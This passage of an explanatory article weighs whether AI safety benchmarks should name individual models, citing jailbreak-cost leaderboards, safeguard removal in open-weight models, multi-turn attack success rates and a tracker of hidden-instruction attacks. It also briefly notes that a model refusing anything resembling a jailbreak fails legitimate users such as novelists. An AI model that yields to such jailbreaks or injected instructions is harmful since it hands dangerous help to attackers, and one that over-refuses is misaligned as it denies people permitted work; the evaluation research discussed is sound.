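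FAR.AI made the opposite choice in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) names four models and estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost of more than $14,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that an attacker could jailbreak Grok in its weakest domain for $24. FAR.AI argues that uneven safeguards fail everyone, because someone refused by one model can try another.

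Naming the weakest model and stating what it costs to jailbreak makes an attacker's search easier, but it puts pressure on the developer to fix the model. The case for publishing these details is stronger for the four models FAR.AI tested, because their developers host them and can add a classifier for all users at once. MLCommons tested models that people have already downloaded, so a published weakness would stay useful to attackers even after the developer fixed the next version.

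### Could attackers fill in the table themselves?

Attackers could often find out which model is weaker without a public benchmark. In the invented example, an attacker who sent ten weapons jailbreaks to each model would get about four unsafe answers from model B and probably none from model A. FAR.AI's results suggest that working jailbreaks are not very hard to find, since random combinations of published techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

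Attackers may not need jailbreaks for models like the eight that MLCommons tested. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models they examined by modifying the models. Someone able to do that would choose the most knowledgeable model, regardless of its resistance to jailbreaks.

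Judging the answers is harder, at least for some hazards. Anyone can see whether a model has written a hateful speech, but a novice can't easily tell whether instructions for a weapon are correct. He could use each model's refusal rate as a rough guide, but a published table would give him a better one. Pooling therefore protects most in the area where MLCommons intends to keep it. For most other hazards it protects little, and the better reason for withholding the cells is that they lack margins of error.

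Even an accurate figure in a benchmark's table could mislead an attacker who plans a long conversation, or a buyer whose customers have long conversations with the model. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with several in succession. With several messages, the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10 to 73.35 per cent, while the rate against Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points.

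Pooling can also hide individual models' results less well over time. If eight models average 18 per cent on a hazard, and the next release adds one model, changes nothing else and reports an average of 20 per cent, readers can calculate the new model's rate as 9 × 20 − 8 × 18 = 36 per cent. This should not work on version 1.1, because MLCommons plans to replace the requests and the evaluator. A benchmark that kept both the same to make its releases comparable would have to add several models at a time to prevent this.

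### Comparisons published since

Nobody seems to have published a response to the MLCommons rule by early December 2026, but other organisations have continued to name models. On 1 December the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its results for instructions hidden in content that a model reads. Within 15 attacks, these succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. That depends on naming the models, because customers can't use a pooled average to choose between companies.

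Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another public ranking the same day. It tests whether models refuse harmful requests, including some disguised with common jailbreak techniques, and whether they still answer harmless ones. The MLCommons results don't measure the second, so a model that rejected anything resembling a jailbreak, harmful or not, could have an excellent Resilience Gap and still be of little use to a novelist who wanted help with a role-play.
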